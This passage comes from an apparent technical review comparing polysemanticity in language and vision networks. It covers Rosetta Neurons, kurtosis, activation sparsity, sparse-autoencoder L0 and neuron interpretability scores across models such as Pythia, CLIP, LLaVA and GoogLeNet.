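For example, with β = 2, κ = 1 and a threshold of s = 3, a network with 10,000 neurons isolates about 100 features to some degree, and about 50 of them pass the threshold. With a million neurons, about 500 pass. The larger network has 100 times as many neurons but only 10 times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share falls from 0.5% to 0.05%. The isolation of the tenth most important feature rises from about 100 to about 10,000. The model therefore predicts that Rosetta Neurons become rarer as a share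 of the network but cleaner, while features far down the ranking remain mixed together.

In this model, α = 1/β, so the measured exponents correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2. Similar exponents for text and images would mean that the importance of features falls off at a similar rate in both. The number of clean neurons could still differ, because κ and the threshold change the count without changing the exponent. For example, one modality could have ten times as many Rosetta Neurons as the other at every size with the same exponent.

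The derivation also assumes there are always more features than neurons, so it can't show that either kind of network uses superposition. Dravid and colleagues recovered the predicted exponents in a simulation, but they built its artificial activations from the isolation scores the model predicts. The simulation therefore shows that the matching procedure can detect this pattern, but not that training produces it.

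### Do the recurring neurons become more selective?

For language models, Dravid and colleagues first looked at each neuron's effect on the output. They measured how closely the neuron's output weights align with each token in the vocabulary and calculated the excess kurtosis of these values. High kurtosis means the neuron strongly affects a small set of tokens. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, average kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta Neurons and stayed near zero for other neurons.

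For image models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a neuron most, with maps of where it fired, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. The share of neurons judged monosemantic rose with model size among Rosetta Neurons and fell among the others. To test GPT-5.4's reliability, the researchers gave it ten new images for each neuron and asked which ones would activate that neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

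These two measures can't be put on one scale because one concerns what a neuron contributes to the output and the other concerns what makes it fire. Dravid and colleagues therefore added a shared measure, the excess kurtosis of a neuron's pre-activation (its value just before the nonlinearity). In both Pythia and OpenCLIP, average excess kurtosis increased with model size for Rosetta Neurons but stayed near zero or fell slightly for other neurons.

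One example suggests that recurrence can reveal differences in selectivity that top-activating examples miss. It compares two neurons from the same layer of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Both had top examples related to JavaScript, but only one was a Rosetta Neuron. The researchers used each neuron to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages and calculated an F1 score, where 1 is perfect. The Rosetta Neuron scored 0.98. The other scored 0.09, barely better than random selection at 0.06, because it also fired on other code, especially PHP. The researchers did not run a similar test on images.

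This is fairly good evidence that the same split develops in language and vision transformers as they grow. It doesn't show which kind of model is more polysemantic at a given size, because Dravid and colleagues compare trends, not levels. A direct comparison of levels would have to account for both network size and how often neurons fire.

### Network size and firing rates

If the number of Rosetta Neurons grows as N^α, their share changes as N^(α − 1). Take α = 0.6 and compare two models, one with 50 times as many neurons as the other. The larger model's share, relative to the smaller one's, is

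50^(−0.4) ≈ 0.21

It therefore has about a fifth of the share, whatever its modality. The figure is about a seventh at α = 0.5 and just under a third at α = 0.7, the two ends of the measured range.

InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, so a language model with 500,000 has 50 times as many. If the same law applied to CNNs, which Dravid and colleagues did not test, the language model would have a much smaller share of recurring neurons even if the difference between text and images had no effect. If recurring neurons are also the monosemantic ones, the language model would look more polysemantic because of its size.

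Human ratings don't clearly show this decline. In the SoLU experiment, raters judged about 35% of ordinary neurons interpretable whether the model had 1 layer or 40, though they mostly saw examples that activated the neurons strongly. So it is unclear how much of any gap between small image networks and large language models comes from size, but a comparison that ignores size is unreliable.

The other difficulty concerns kurtosis. Consider a neuron that is either on or off, and on for a fraction p of inputs. Its excess kurtosis is

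(1 − 6p(1 − p)) / (p(1 − p))

This depends only on how often the neuron fires, not on what makes it fire:

| Neuron | Fires on | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to one common feature | 5% of inputs | 15 |
| Responds to five unrelated features, each on 0.2% of inputs | 1% of inputs | 95 |

The polysemantic neuron scores about six times as high as the monosemantic one. The measure would work better if all features were equally common, because a neuron with five meanings would then fire about five times as often as a neuron with one, and so have lower kurtosis. But text features may well be rarer than image features. If so, text neurons would tend to have higher kurtosis than image neurons with the same number of meanings, and would look more monosemantic. This is a particular problem because theory predicts that rare features lead to more sharing of neurons.

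Real pre-activations are continuous rather than on or off, and kurtosis can help detect when a neuron mixes many features. If a neuron adds up 100 independent signals of equal strength, each on for 1% of inputs, the total has an excess kurtosis of about 0.95. The values near zero for non-Rosetta neurons are therefore what we would expect if each one mixes many features. Kurtosis is much less useful for distinguishing a neuron with one rare meaning from a neuron with five.

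### Image and text neurons in one network

Some models process images and text with the same neurons, so size, depth and nonlinearity are the same for both. In LLaVA 1.5, for example, an image encoder turns a picture into vectors, which a language model takes as input along with the text tokens. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) examined all 352,256 MLP neurons in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.5, and later examined a similar model, the 8-billion-parameter InternVL 2.5.

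They ran 23,000 images with detailed descriptions through the model and kept the 50 examples that activated each neuron most. For each example, they checked whether the neuron responded strongly to the image, the text, both or neither. If more than 80% of a neuron's examples were of one type, the neuron clearly belonged to that type:

| Type | LLaVA 1.5 | InternVL 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
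| Text | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multimodal (both) | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Unknown (neither) | 5.7% | 12.8% |

About 69% of the neurons in each model had no clear type. The clearest visual and text neurons were mostly in early and middle layers, and multimodal ones were more common in late layers. A multimodal neuron isn't necessarily polysemantic. For example, one fired on both pictures of doughnuts and the word "doughnuts", which most people would count as one meaning.

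Xu and colleagues also measured how well short explanations predict what neurons do. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote an explanation from five of a neuron's top examples, and another program used it to predict the neuron's activations on other examples. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. As a comparison, GPT-4o also wrote explanations from five randomly chosen examples:

| Neurons | LLaVA, top examples | LLaVA, random examples | InternVL, top examples | InternVL, random examples |
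|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.160 | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.132 |
| Text | 0.240 | 0.149 | 0.194 | 0.104 |
| Multimodal | 0.235 | 0.175 | 0.185 | 0.154 |

Text neurons appear easier to explain than visual neurons in both models, the opposite of what the 2022 claim might lead us to expect. However, different programs made the predictions for text and images. For text, GPT-4o gave every token a value from 0 to 10. For images, Grounded SAM 2 outlined the objects that matched the explanation and gave every patch a 1 or a 0. A 1 or a 0 doesn't show how strongly a patch activates the neuron, and Grounded SAM 2 probably handles textures and vague concepts badly.

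The comparison with random examples suggests that this matters. In LLaVA, using top examples instead of random ones improved the score by 0.091 for text neurons but only 0.020 for visual neurons. Visual neurons might be harder to explain, or the image program might have been unable to use better explanations. A neuron with one meaning that is hard to put into words would also score badly.

Xu and colleagues found polysemantic neurons of every type but did not count them. One visual neuron responded to people in some images and to a bracket in others. A text neuron fired on phrases such as "There are" in some descriptions and on "laptop", "monitor" and "mouse" in another. A multimodal neuron responded to both doughnuts and carrots. The researchers note that it isn't always clear whether a neuron is polysemantic, since "airplane" and "airport" could be two concepts or one, aviation.

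Even if they had counted, the data would have favoured the text neurons, because all the text described images. It could not show whether a neuron also responded to computer code, legal language or Korean. In LLaVA, the neurons also come from a model that learned to process text before images. They may have kept their original functions and taken on visual ones later, so they may be weak evidence about a network that learned from images alone.

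### The two encoders of CLIP

Comparing CLIP's image and text encoders is another way to control for some differences. In many versions, both are transformers trained together on the same image-caption pairs with the same objective. The comparison would still be imperfect because the text encoder is usually smaller and sees mostly short captions. It also doesn't predict the next token, so it isn't a language model of the kind discussed in 2022.

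Research on CLIP has concentrated on images. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) reports that most sparse autoencoders for CLIP were trained on the image encoder alone. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) traced the effect of individual neurons through later attention layers to the output. It found that each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images and that neurons often corresponded to unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. A CLIP neuron can therefore have a significant effect on only a small share of images and still be polysemantic.

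The closest thing to a comparison of the two encoders comes from Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*. For each dimension of CLIP's final output, they collected the 20 images and the 20 texts with the highest values. They then used embedding models to compare the similarity S₊ of each pair of top examples with the similarity S₋ of a pair of random examples. They calculated two scores, both averaged over all pairs:

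- EmbSim is (S₊ − S₋)/S₋, the relative increase in similarity.
- WinRate is the share of pairs for which S₊ is greater than S₋.

EmbSim is very sensitive to the baseline. With the similarities from the earlier invented example, it would be 0.2 for the image neuron (0.6 against a baseline of 0.5) and 3 for the text neuron (0.4 against 0.1). Yan and colleagues introduced WinRate because the scales differ between modalities. It helps because a dimension with no structure should score about 50% in both, but WinRate still depends on how much similarities vary. If random pairs are all about equally similar, a pair needs only a tiny increase in similarity to win almost every comparison, while the same increase makes little difference if the random pairs vary widely.

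The main results average the two scores, which brings back the problem of scale. Yan and colleagues use the scores to compare ways of training or modifying CLIP within each modality. For example, sparse autoencoders improved the scores for both images and texts. Yan and colleagues don't use the scores to decide whether images or text produce more polysemantic units, and the units they study are dimensions of CLIP's final output, not MLP neurons.

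Their examples also show that the same dimension can look quite different in text and in images. The top texts for one dimension were about affectionate couples, while most of its top images contained the colour red. For another, the top texts expressed strong emotions, but the top images had no clear pattern. These dimensions might therefore seem monosemantic when judged by their texts but not when judged by their images.

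This is less surprising if CLIP represents images and text in partly separate ways. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) found that most of the concepts sparse autoencoders extracted from four vision-language models were specific to either images or text. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders on image and text vectors and looked for latents in each that represented the same 65 kinds of object. The cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the directions of the matching image and text latents averaged 0.511. It would be 0 if the directions were the same for every object.

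Counting features per dimension in this shared space is therefore difficult. We could count "dog" once, because it is one concept, or twice, because it has two directions. Both modalities also use the same dimensions, so we can't divide each modality's count by its own number of dimensions. Comparing the MLP neurons inside the two encoders would avoid both problems.

*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) describes a method that could be adapted to compare language and vision models. It takes the vector that enters an MLP layer and multiplies each entry by the neuron's weight for that entry. Apart from a constant, the neuron's pre-activation is the sum of these products, so the list of products shows which parts of the input made the neuron fire. Inputs that activate the neuron for the same reason should have similar lists. The method clusters these lists, and the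 number of clusters gives a rough count of the neuron's meanings. It doesn't need a separate embedding model, which removes one of the main obstacles to comparing image and text scores.

Foote applied the method to every neuron in GPT-2 small. One neuron's main behaviour outnumbered a rarer one by almost 50 to 1, so a person reading 20 examples could easily have missed the rarer one. For images, Foote tested only a related training method, on a network with 64 hidden neurons that recognises handwritten digits. To compare CLIP's encoders, researchers would still have to set the clustering threshold separately for each. If the vectors entering one encoder's MLP layers are generally more alike, using the same threshold for both would produce fewer clusters for that encoder, even if its neurons had just as many meanings.

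## Activation sparsity in text and image networks

The prediction that language models share neurons more depends on how rare features are, and nobody has measured that for text or for images. Researchers have measured two related quantities in both kinds of network. Papers call all three "sparsity", but they are different things:

- Feature sparsity is how rarely a feature is present in the data. In theory, rare features share neurons more readily, so this is the quantity that should affect polysemanticity.
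- Activation sparsity is how rarely a neuron fires. It depends on the data, but also on how training distributed the features over the neurons.
- The sparsity of an SAE's code is how few latents are active at one position (the L0). The L0 estimates how many features are present at once, but only if each latent corresponds to one feature.

### Why a neuron that rarely fires can have many meanings

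If several features activate a neuron and seldom occur together, the neuron's firing rate q is roughly the sum of their frequencies. If each feature is present at a fraction p of positions, the neuron has about q/p meanings. A neuron that fires at 3% of positions could respond to one feature that occurs at 3% of them, or to 30 unrelated features that each occur at 0.1%. Neither the firing rate nor kurtosis is enough to distinguish the two cases.

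In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) measured how often neurons fire in two transformers of similar shape. T5-Base was trained to fill in missing stretches of text, and ViT-B/16 was trained to classify images. Both have 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. ViTs normally use GeLU, whose output is hardly ever exactly zero, so they trained theirs with ReLU instead, which lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. They counted a neuron as active whenever its output was above zero.

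Before training, about half of T5's neurons were active at any one position. After training, the average was 3.0% in T5 and 6.3% in the ViT, or about 92 and 194 neurons per layer. What this implies about meanings depends entirely on how rare we assume the features to be:

| Frequency of each text feature | Frequency of each image feature | Meanings per text neuron | Meanings per image neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
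| 0.1% | 0.1% | 30 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 0.21% | 30 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 | 6 |

If text and image features were equally rare, the image neurons would have about twice as many meanings as the text neurons. The text neurons would have more only if text features were less than about half as common as image features. This calculation is rough because a weak positive output may be interference from other features rather than a real response.

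In the first layer of a trained T5, about 93.5% of the neurons fired less than 10% of the time over 409,600 positions. A few fired about half the time, and every neuron fired at least once, so the averages don't come from a few neurons that always fire and many that never do.

### Whether firing rates reflect the data

Li and colleagues ran several experiments that make it doubtful that T5's lower activation rate means text features are rarer. They trained ViTs on ordinary pictures with random labels, and on images made of random pixels. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons in every layer were active, even though random pixels contain no curves or dogs' heads. When they trained a ViT on an endless supply of new random images and labels, so that it could not memorise them, the share of active neurons in the middle layers rose to between about 10% and 20%, still far below the half that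 were active before training.

A tentative explanation is that training itself switches neurons off. A proof for a simplified network with random output weights shows that the first training step tends to reduce any positive activation, whatever the correct answer is. The proof doesn't apply to later steps, but in practice the share of active neurons kept falling for a while before levelling off.

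Training choices can also change the share of active neurons by about as much as the difference between T5 and the ViT. On a smaller version of ImageNet, an ordinary ViT had 5.7% of its neurons active. Adding a penalty on the size of the activations lowered this to 3.3%, close to T5's figure, and reduced accuracy only from 74.9% to 74.6%. In two ResNets trained on the same images, every layer had more than 10% of its neurons active, so two image networks can differ in this share by as much as a text transformer and an image transformer.

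Another experiment gives somewhat better evidence of a real difference between the two tasks. Li and colleagues trained networks whose MLP layers kept only the k largest activations at each position. T5 closely matched its usual performance with k = 64, about 2% of the 3,072 neurons in a layer, while the ViT needed k = 256, about 8%. The ViT therefore seems to need more neurons at once, but filling in text and naming images are such different tasks that the features may not be the cause.

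### Neurons that are never exactly off

Counting zeros doesn't measure sparsity in most newer language models. In their MLP layers, each neuron's output is the product of two numbers, one of which has passed through a smooth function such as GELU, so the output is practically never exactly zero. The output can also be strongly positive or negative, and a neuron could in principle have a different meaning for each sign.

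Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured how many activations a model can do without. At each position, they kept just enough of the largest activations to make up a chosen fraction of the total size and set the rest to zero. For example, if a layer's activations are 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and the fraction is 90%, the rule keeps the 8 and the 1 and sets both 0.5s to zero, which removes half of the activations. The critical sparsity is the largest share of activations they could remove while the model kept at least 99% of its accuracy on a set of language tasks.

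| Model family | Critical sparsity, smallest model | Critical sparsity, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 50% (1 billion parameters) | 74% (27 billion) |
| Llama 3 | 44% (1 billion) | 52% (8 billion) |
| Qwen2.5 | 47% (0.5 billion) | 66% (32 billion) |

The largest Gemma model thus needed about 26% of its neurons at a typical position, while 3.0% were active in T5. The two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't mean that newer models are denser. Szatkowski and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on sparsity because they applied the same fraction to every layer, and a rule adapted to each layer might remove more neurons.

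Weak activations make many neurons look polysemantic, but if a model performs almost as well without half or more of its smallest activations at every position, many weak activations have little effect on what it does. Some of the extra meanings that appear only at low activations may therefore matter less than a list of examples suggests. However, the critical sparsity varied considerably from task to task, so an activation that can be removed for one task may matter for another.

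This study covered only language models. The method is not specific to text, and researchers could apply it to a ViT with its usual GeLU, without retraining the model with ReLU.

### Active latents per token and per patch

The largest reported difference between text and images is in SAE codes. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on every layer of CLIP-B/32 and compared them with other researchers' SAEs for GPT-2 Small. The L0 was 12 to 74 per token for GPT-2 Small and roughly 500 or more per 32-by-32-pixel patch for CLIP. The paper describes the explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that an SAE reproduces, as comparable. Its heading for this result calls vision SAE "sparsity" higher, but the higher L0 means that the image code is less sparse.

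Joseph and colleagues propose four explanations:

- Images may contain denser information than language. They may also lack language's power-law distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are very rare.
- A patch may cover more content than a token. CLIP-B/32 reads an image as about 50 positions, while GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens, about 20 times as many. Dividing 500 by 20 gives 25, which is within the range for text.
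- Positions in a ViT have different functions. Besides the patches, there is an extra position called the CLS token, which collects information about the whole image. An SAE for the image encoder of Kandinsky, an image generator, had an L0 of 122,631 at this one position. The researchers scale this down to 479 per patch and then to 120, which are the results of dividing by 256 patches and by 1,024 tokens.
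- Researchers adapted the training methods for vision SAEs from work on language. Methods designed for images might produce sparser codes.

Only the first of these would directly support the idea that features are more common in images. The third doesn't fit the team's CLIP results well. In SAEs trained on all positions of the residual stream, the CLS token had a lower L0 than the average position in every layer. The gap ranged from 10 against 718 in the third layer to 1,189 against 1,405 in the last. The CLS token therefore can't be the reason CLIP's average is so high.

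### Comparing positions or whole inputs

The second explanation replaces a comparison of positions with a comparison of whole inputs:

| Network | L0 per position | Positions | Total for one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/32 | 500 | 50 | 25,000 |
| GPT-2 Small, lowest | 12 | 1,024 | 12,288 |
| GPT-2 Small, highest | 74 | 1,024 | 75,776 |

By this measure the difference disappears, since the image's total falls within the range for 1,024 tokens of text. But a 50-token caption would have a total of only 600 to 3,700, far fewer than the image, and there is no particular reason to compare an image with 1,024 tokens rather than 50. The totals also count a latent once for every position where it is active, so they don't measure how many different things an input contains.

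For questions about polysemanticity, activation sparsity in text and image networks should be compared per position (a text token or an image patch), since features interfere only within a position. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) likewise treats image patches and text tokens as equivalent units when it trains sparse autoencoders on both.

The second explanation is still relevant, because a large patch may contain more features than a token does. But patch size is a design choice, so researchers could test its effect by training SAEs on two versions of CLIP, one with patches half as wide and therefore four times as many. If the amount of content in a patch determines the L0, the L0 should fall from 500 towards 125 with the smaller patches. If it stayed near 500, something else would have to explain the density.

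L0 alone doesn't show how rare individual features are, because that also depends on the size of the dictionary. Each Prisma SAE has 49,152 latents, or 64 for every dimension of CLIP's activations, so an L0 of 500 means that the average latent is active at about 1% of patches. With the same L0 and a dictionary four times as large, the average latent would be active a quarter as often. Joseph and colleagues don't give the dictionary sizes for GPT-2 Small alongside their comparison.

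An SAE's nominal size can overstate how many latents it uses, because some never activate. In one SAE trained only on CLS tokens from the third layer, only 2.5% of the latents, about 1,250, were ever active. Its L0 was 712, so more than half of those were active for a typical image.

### How training settings change the L0

Detailed results in *Prisma* suggest that much of the difference from text could come from the SAEs. An ordinary SAE has a coefficient that sets how strongly training penalises active latents. For SAEs trained on image patches, the researchers used very different coefficients in neighbouring layers:

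| Layer | Penalty coefficient | L0 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth | 0.00000009 | 855 | 99% |
| Eleventh | 0.0001 | 89 | 72% |
| Twelfth | 0.0000003 | 829 | 99% |

With the much stronger penalty, the L0 was about a tenth of its value in the layers on either side and close to the upper end of the range for GPT-2 Small. The reconstruction explained clearly less of the variance, but replacing the real activations with it harmed CLIP's performance only about 1% as much as setting them to zero did.

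In ten of the twelve layers, the L0 was above 768, the number of entries in the activation vector, so the code was hardly sparse. The L0 was probably this high because the weak penalties did little to switch latents off, and it can't be read as a count of the features in a patch.

The CLS token gives a cleaner comparison because the team trained two types of SAE on it in the same network. The ordinary SAEs had an L0 between 314 and 935, depending on the layer, while the top-k SAEs kept only the 64 strongest latents. In all twelve layers, the top-k SAE had 5 to 15 times fewer active latents, and its explained variance was higher than the ordinary SAE's or within one percentage point of it. In the last layer, the top-k SAE explained 84% of the variance with 64 latents, while the ordinary SAE explained 65% with 386.

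However, we can't use a top-k SAE to measure how many features are present. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* defines its code as having exactly k active latents, so the researcher chooses the L0. To compare text and images, we would have to find how large k must be to reach a given quality in each. For GPT-2, Joseph and colleagues cite work in which top-k SAEs performed best with k between 32 and 256. The values they tried for CLIP, 64 and 128, are within this range, so the large difference between ordinary SAEs for text and images may shrink or disappear with top-k SAEs.

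However, the team found polysemantic latents in its top-k SAEs with k at 64 and 128, and suggests that CLIP may need a higher k. A few latents can reconstruct activations well without being the right ones, and *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an incorrect L0 makes SAEs learn incorrect features. The appropriate L0 for CLIP could therefore be higher than 128 but still far below the values of the ordinary SAEs.

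### Image and text positions in one model

Later studies have counted active latents at image and text positions inside the same language model. As in LLaVA, a small network called a projector connects the image encoder to the language model. Activations at both kinds of position then have the same number of dimensions, so a single SAE can describe them.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, connected a CLIP encoder to Gemma-2-2B and trained only the projector. They then applied SAEs that others had trained on Gemma's text activations. In early layers, image positions activated more latents than text positions did, and the SAEs reconstructed them less accurately. Both differences had largely disappeared by about layer 18 of 26.

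This comparison holds the dictionary size and training constant, but the SAEs were trained only on text. The image codes may be denser because a dictionary of text features needs many latents to approximate a vector that it fits badly. The high reconstruction error in the same layers supports this explanation.

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*. They found the same pattern in two Gemma models, but in Llama 3.1 8B the image positions stayed dense and badly reconstructed in every layer. They then trained new projectors with an added loss term that penalised the SAE's reconstruction error on image positions, leaving the image encoder, language model and SAE unchanged. With the new projectors, image positions in both Gemma and Llama had about as few active latents as text from the first layer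 on.

If the new projectors achieved this by discarding visual detail that the text dictionary couldn't represent, performance on standard image benchmarks suggests that they discarded little that the models needed. Results improved on most benchmarks with Llama and generally fell slightly with the smaller Gemma model. So the same images can produce dense or sparse codes depending on how a projector encodes them for the language model.

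*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports a related mismatch in SAEs that were first trained on a language model and then trained further on a multimodal version of it. SAEs trained further only on text positions had the lowest reconstruction error and stayed closest to the original dictionary, while those trained further only on image positions changed more in the early layers. This comparison also favours text, because the text-only and image-only SAEs both started from a text dictionary.

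In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on a mixture of image and text positions in the multimodal model LLaVA-Next. The SAEs had about 32,000 latents and an average L0 of only 5, a hundredth of the Prisma figure. When the activations at all image positions were replaced with the SAEs' reconstructions, the model answered questions about images only slightly less accurately.

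That result is less impressive than it sounds. Rajaram and colleagues also found that setting the image positions to zero after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of the model's descriptions, apparently because the text positions had already taken up the information. Three of their five SAEs are in layers 16, 20 and 24, where even a poor reconstruction of the image positions might do no harm. They also report a single average L0 for image and text positions together, so the image positions could be denser.

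### Whether denser image codes support the prediction

At face value, the Prisma figures would mean that an image patch contains roughly 7 to 40 times as many features as a token, which would leave features in an image network less room to share neurons. But within CLIP, changing either the strength of the penalty or the type of SAE changed the L0 by up to about tenfold, and a different projector removed the difference between image and text positions. The later studies neither confirm nor rule out a smaller difference, since none trained matched SAEs on separate text and image networks.

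The ViT used two to four times as many neurons at once as T5, which agrees with the direction of the SAE results. Image positions therefore plausibly represent somewhat more things at once than text positions do. This supports the prediction only weakly, because the tasks differed and the firing rates were easy to change. The SAE comparison is also indirect, since the SAEs mostly describe the residual stream, which has no neurons that could be polysemantic.

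Even a well-measured difference in L0 would show only how much features could share dimensions. Suppose a text layer has 50 of its 5,000 features active at each position, and an image layer of the same width has 500 of its 50,000 active. In both layers, the average feature is active at 1% of positions. The text layer has the lower L0, but the image layer represents ten times as many features per dimension.

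## Effects of architecture, scale and training objective

The language models behind the 2022 claim differed from InceptionV1 in input, size, architecture and task. Comparing image models with one another, and language models with one another, gives some idea of how much the last three matter. Most such comparisons measure how well people or programs can interpret individual neurons, which is only indirect evidence about polysemanticity.

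### Matching images to units

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether people can predict what activates a unit. A crowd worker saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The worker then saw two more images, one of each kind, and had to pick the one that activated the unit strongly. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The researchers sampled 84 units from each of nine models, and 30 people judged each unit.

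Six of the models were ordinary image classifiers: GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), ResNet-50, a wider ResNet-50, DenseNet-201, the newer CNN ConvNeXt and a ViT. Two were CLIP models, one a ResNet and the other a ViT. The last was a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small image changes designed to mislead it.

People scored about 80% on all nine models, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. The researchers chose their sample size to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so they could have missed smaller ones. People scored lower on the ViT and ConvNeXt than on GoogLeNet, although ConvNeXt has 89 million parameters and GoogLeNet only 6.8 million. Since ConvNeXt is a CNN, the transformer architecture may not be why the ViT did worse than GoogLeNet. SemanticLens also gave ResNets higher clarity than ViTs, but with different cropping methods.

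A polysemantic unit can score high on this task. If a unit responds to cats and cars, the nine reference images will probably show both, and a worker can match a new picture of a car to the cars. Suppose that a unit has ten equally common meanings, and that workers guess only when none of the nine references shares the new image's meaning. They would guess about 39% of the time (0.9⁹) and be right about 81% of the time overall. The typical score of 80% is therefore compatible with a great deal of polysemanticity. A monosemantic unit would score near 50% if its meaning were too abstract for people to recognise.

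The researchers also made the task harder for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version by taking the new images from less extreme activations. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile. The drop could mean that units have further meanings at weaker activations, but a single feature may also be harder to see when it is weakly present. Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit fires and how well people understood it, which is another reason not to infer a unit's meanings from how often it fires.

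### The same test on 835 image models

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the workers with a program. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a new image q and a set of reference images E, according to an embedding model tuned to human judgements of similarity. With q⁺ and q⁻ for the strongly and weakly activating new images, and E⁺ and E⁻ for the two sets of references, the program calculates

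D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

and converts D into a probability of choosing correctly. The average over 20 such tasks is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score, for which chance is again 0.5. Across the models in the human experiment, the score's correlation with the workers' accuracy was 0.98. For single units it was 0.80, close to the maximum that the noise in the human answers allows.

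The program scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. At the time of the 2022 claim, most of what researchers knew about neurons in vision models came from GoogLeNet. If they had studied a typical image model instead, the contrast with language models might have looked smaller.

More accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. If an old image classifier has more interpretable units than a modern language model, part of the difference could therefore come from the classifier's age.

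An 11-point spread in averages can reflect a large difference in how many units make sense. In the models with the most varied units, the units fell into two groups, one scoring well and one only slightly above 0.5. If the two groups score 0.92 and 0.55, for example, an average of 0.91 means that about 3% of the units are in the low group, while an average of 0.80 means that about a third are.

Within models, scores started high, fell over the first fifth of the layers, then rose steadily until dropping again at the very end. Elhage and colleagues found that polysemantic neurons become more common with depth in InceptionV1. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the scores are averaged over hundreds of models, but the difference is further reason to doubt that the score tracks the number of meanings.

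The score also barely distinguishes units from SAE latents in GoogLeNet. The raw units of one layer averaged 0.912, and the latents of several SAEs trained on that layer scored about the same. In a less interpretable layer of a ResNet-50, SAEs raised the average from 0.854 to as much as 0.922. Either GoogLeNet's units were already about as interpretable as latents, or the test is too easy to show the difference.

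### Explaining neurons in language models

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues developed the most widely used automatic test for text in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). The score is the correlation between a neuron's real activations and those that a language model, here GPT-4, predicts from a short explanation, as in the later work on LLaVA. They applied the test to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI, where they worked, reports that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, reached 0.8. The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) report that scores were lower in deeper layers and fell steeply as the model under study got larger.

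A neuron can score low because it has several meanings or because GPT-4 couldn't describe its one meaning. One experiment helps to separate these explanations. Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for combinations of neurons that GPT-4 could explain well. Atkinson and Feucht report that these combinations scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's single neurons. GPT-4 could therefore explain some combinations very well, but not most single neurons. However, the search selected combinations for their scores, so the result doesn't show that every neuron is a mixture of equally explainable parts.

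The decline with depth probably occurs because early neurons respond to particular tokens, which an explanation can list. Growing polysemanticity is a less likely cause, because human inspection found the early layers of language models to be the most polysemantic. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar decline for another method, which summarises a neuron as a graph of the token sequences that activate it. These graphs predicted the behaviour of early neurons well and that of later neurons progressively worse.

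The decline in explanation scores with model size is equally ambiguous. It is consistent with Dravid and colleagues' finding that recurring neurons make up a smaller share of larger networks, but larger models may also have more sophisticated neurons that GPT-4 couldn't describe. The human test on image models showed no such decline, but participants only had to match pictures at the extremes of a neuron's activation, which is much easier than predicting activations from a written description.

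Later papers differ on how well single neurons work as units for interpreting a model. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) reports interpretability scores below 0.4 for strongly activated neurons and about 0.7 for strongly activated SAE latents. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons can describe a language model's computation about as sparsely as SAE latents can. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. These results are compatible because a neuron can be one of the few that matter for agreement and still do unrelated things in other sentences.

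### Layer width and the number of active neurons

If a layer has more neurons, fewer features have to share each one. Limiting how many neurons can be active at once should also reduce polysemanticity. A neuron that responds to many features would use up one of the few active slots whenever any of those features occurred, and could add only the same direction to the output each time.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) tested both ideas on small language models trained on simple children's stories. The models have five layers and differ in how many neurons each layer has and how many can be active at each position. To score a neuron, GPT-4o-mini described it from the examples that activated it most, then used the description to try to tell ten new examples that activated the neuron from ten that didn't. The table shows average accuracy for 100 neurons per model.

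| Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | None | 56.5% |
| 1,024 | None | 60.5% |
| 8,192 | None | 66.7% |
| 8,192 | 8 | 86.6% |

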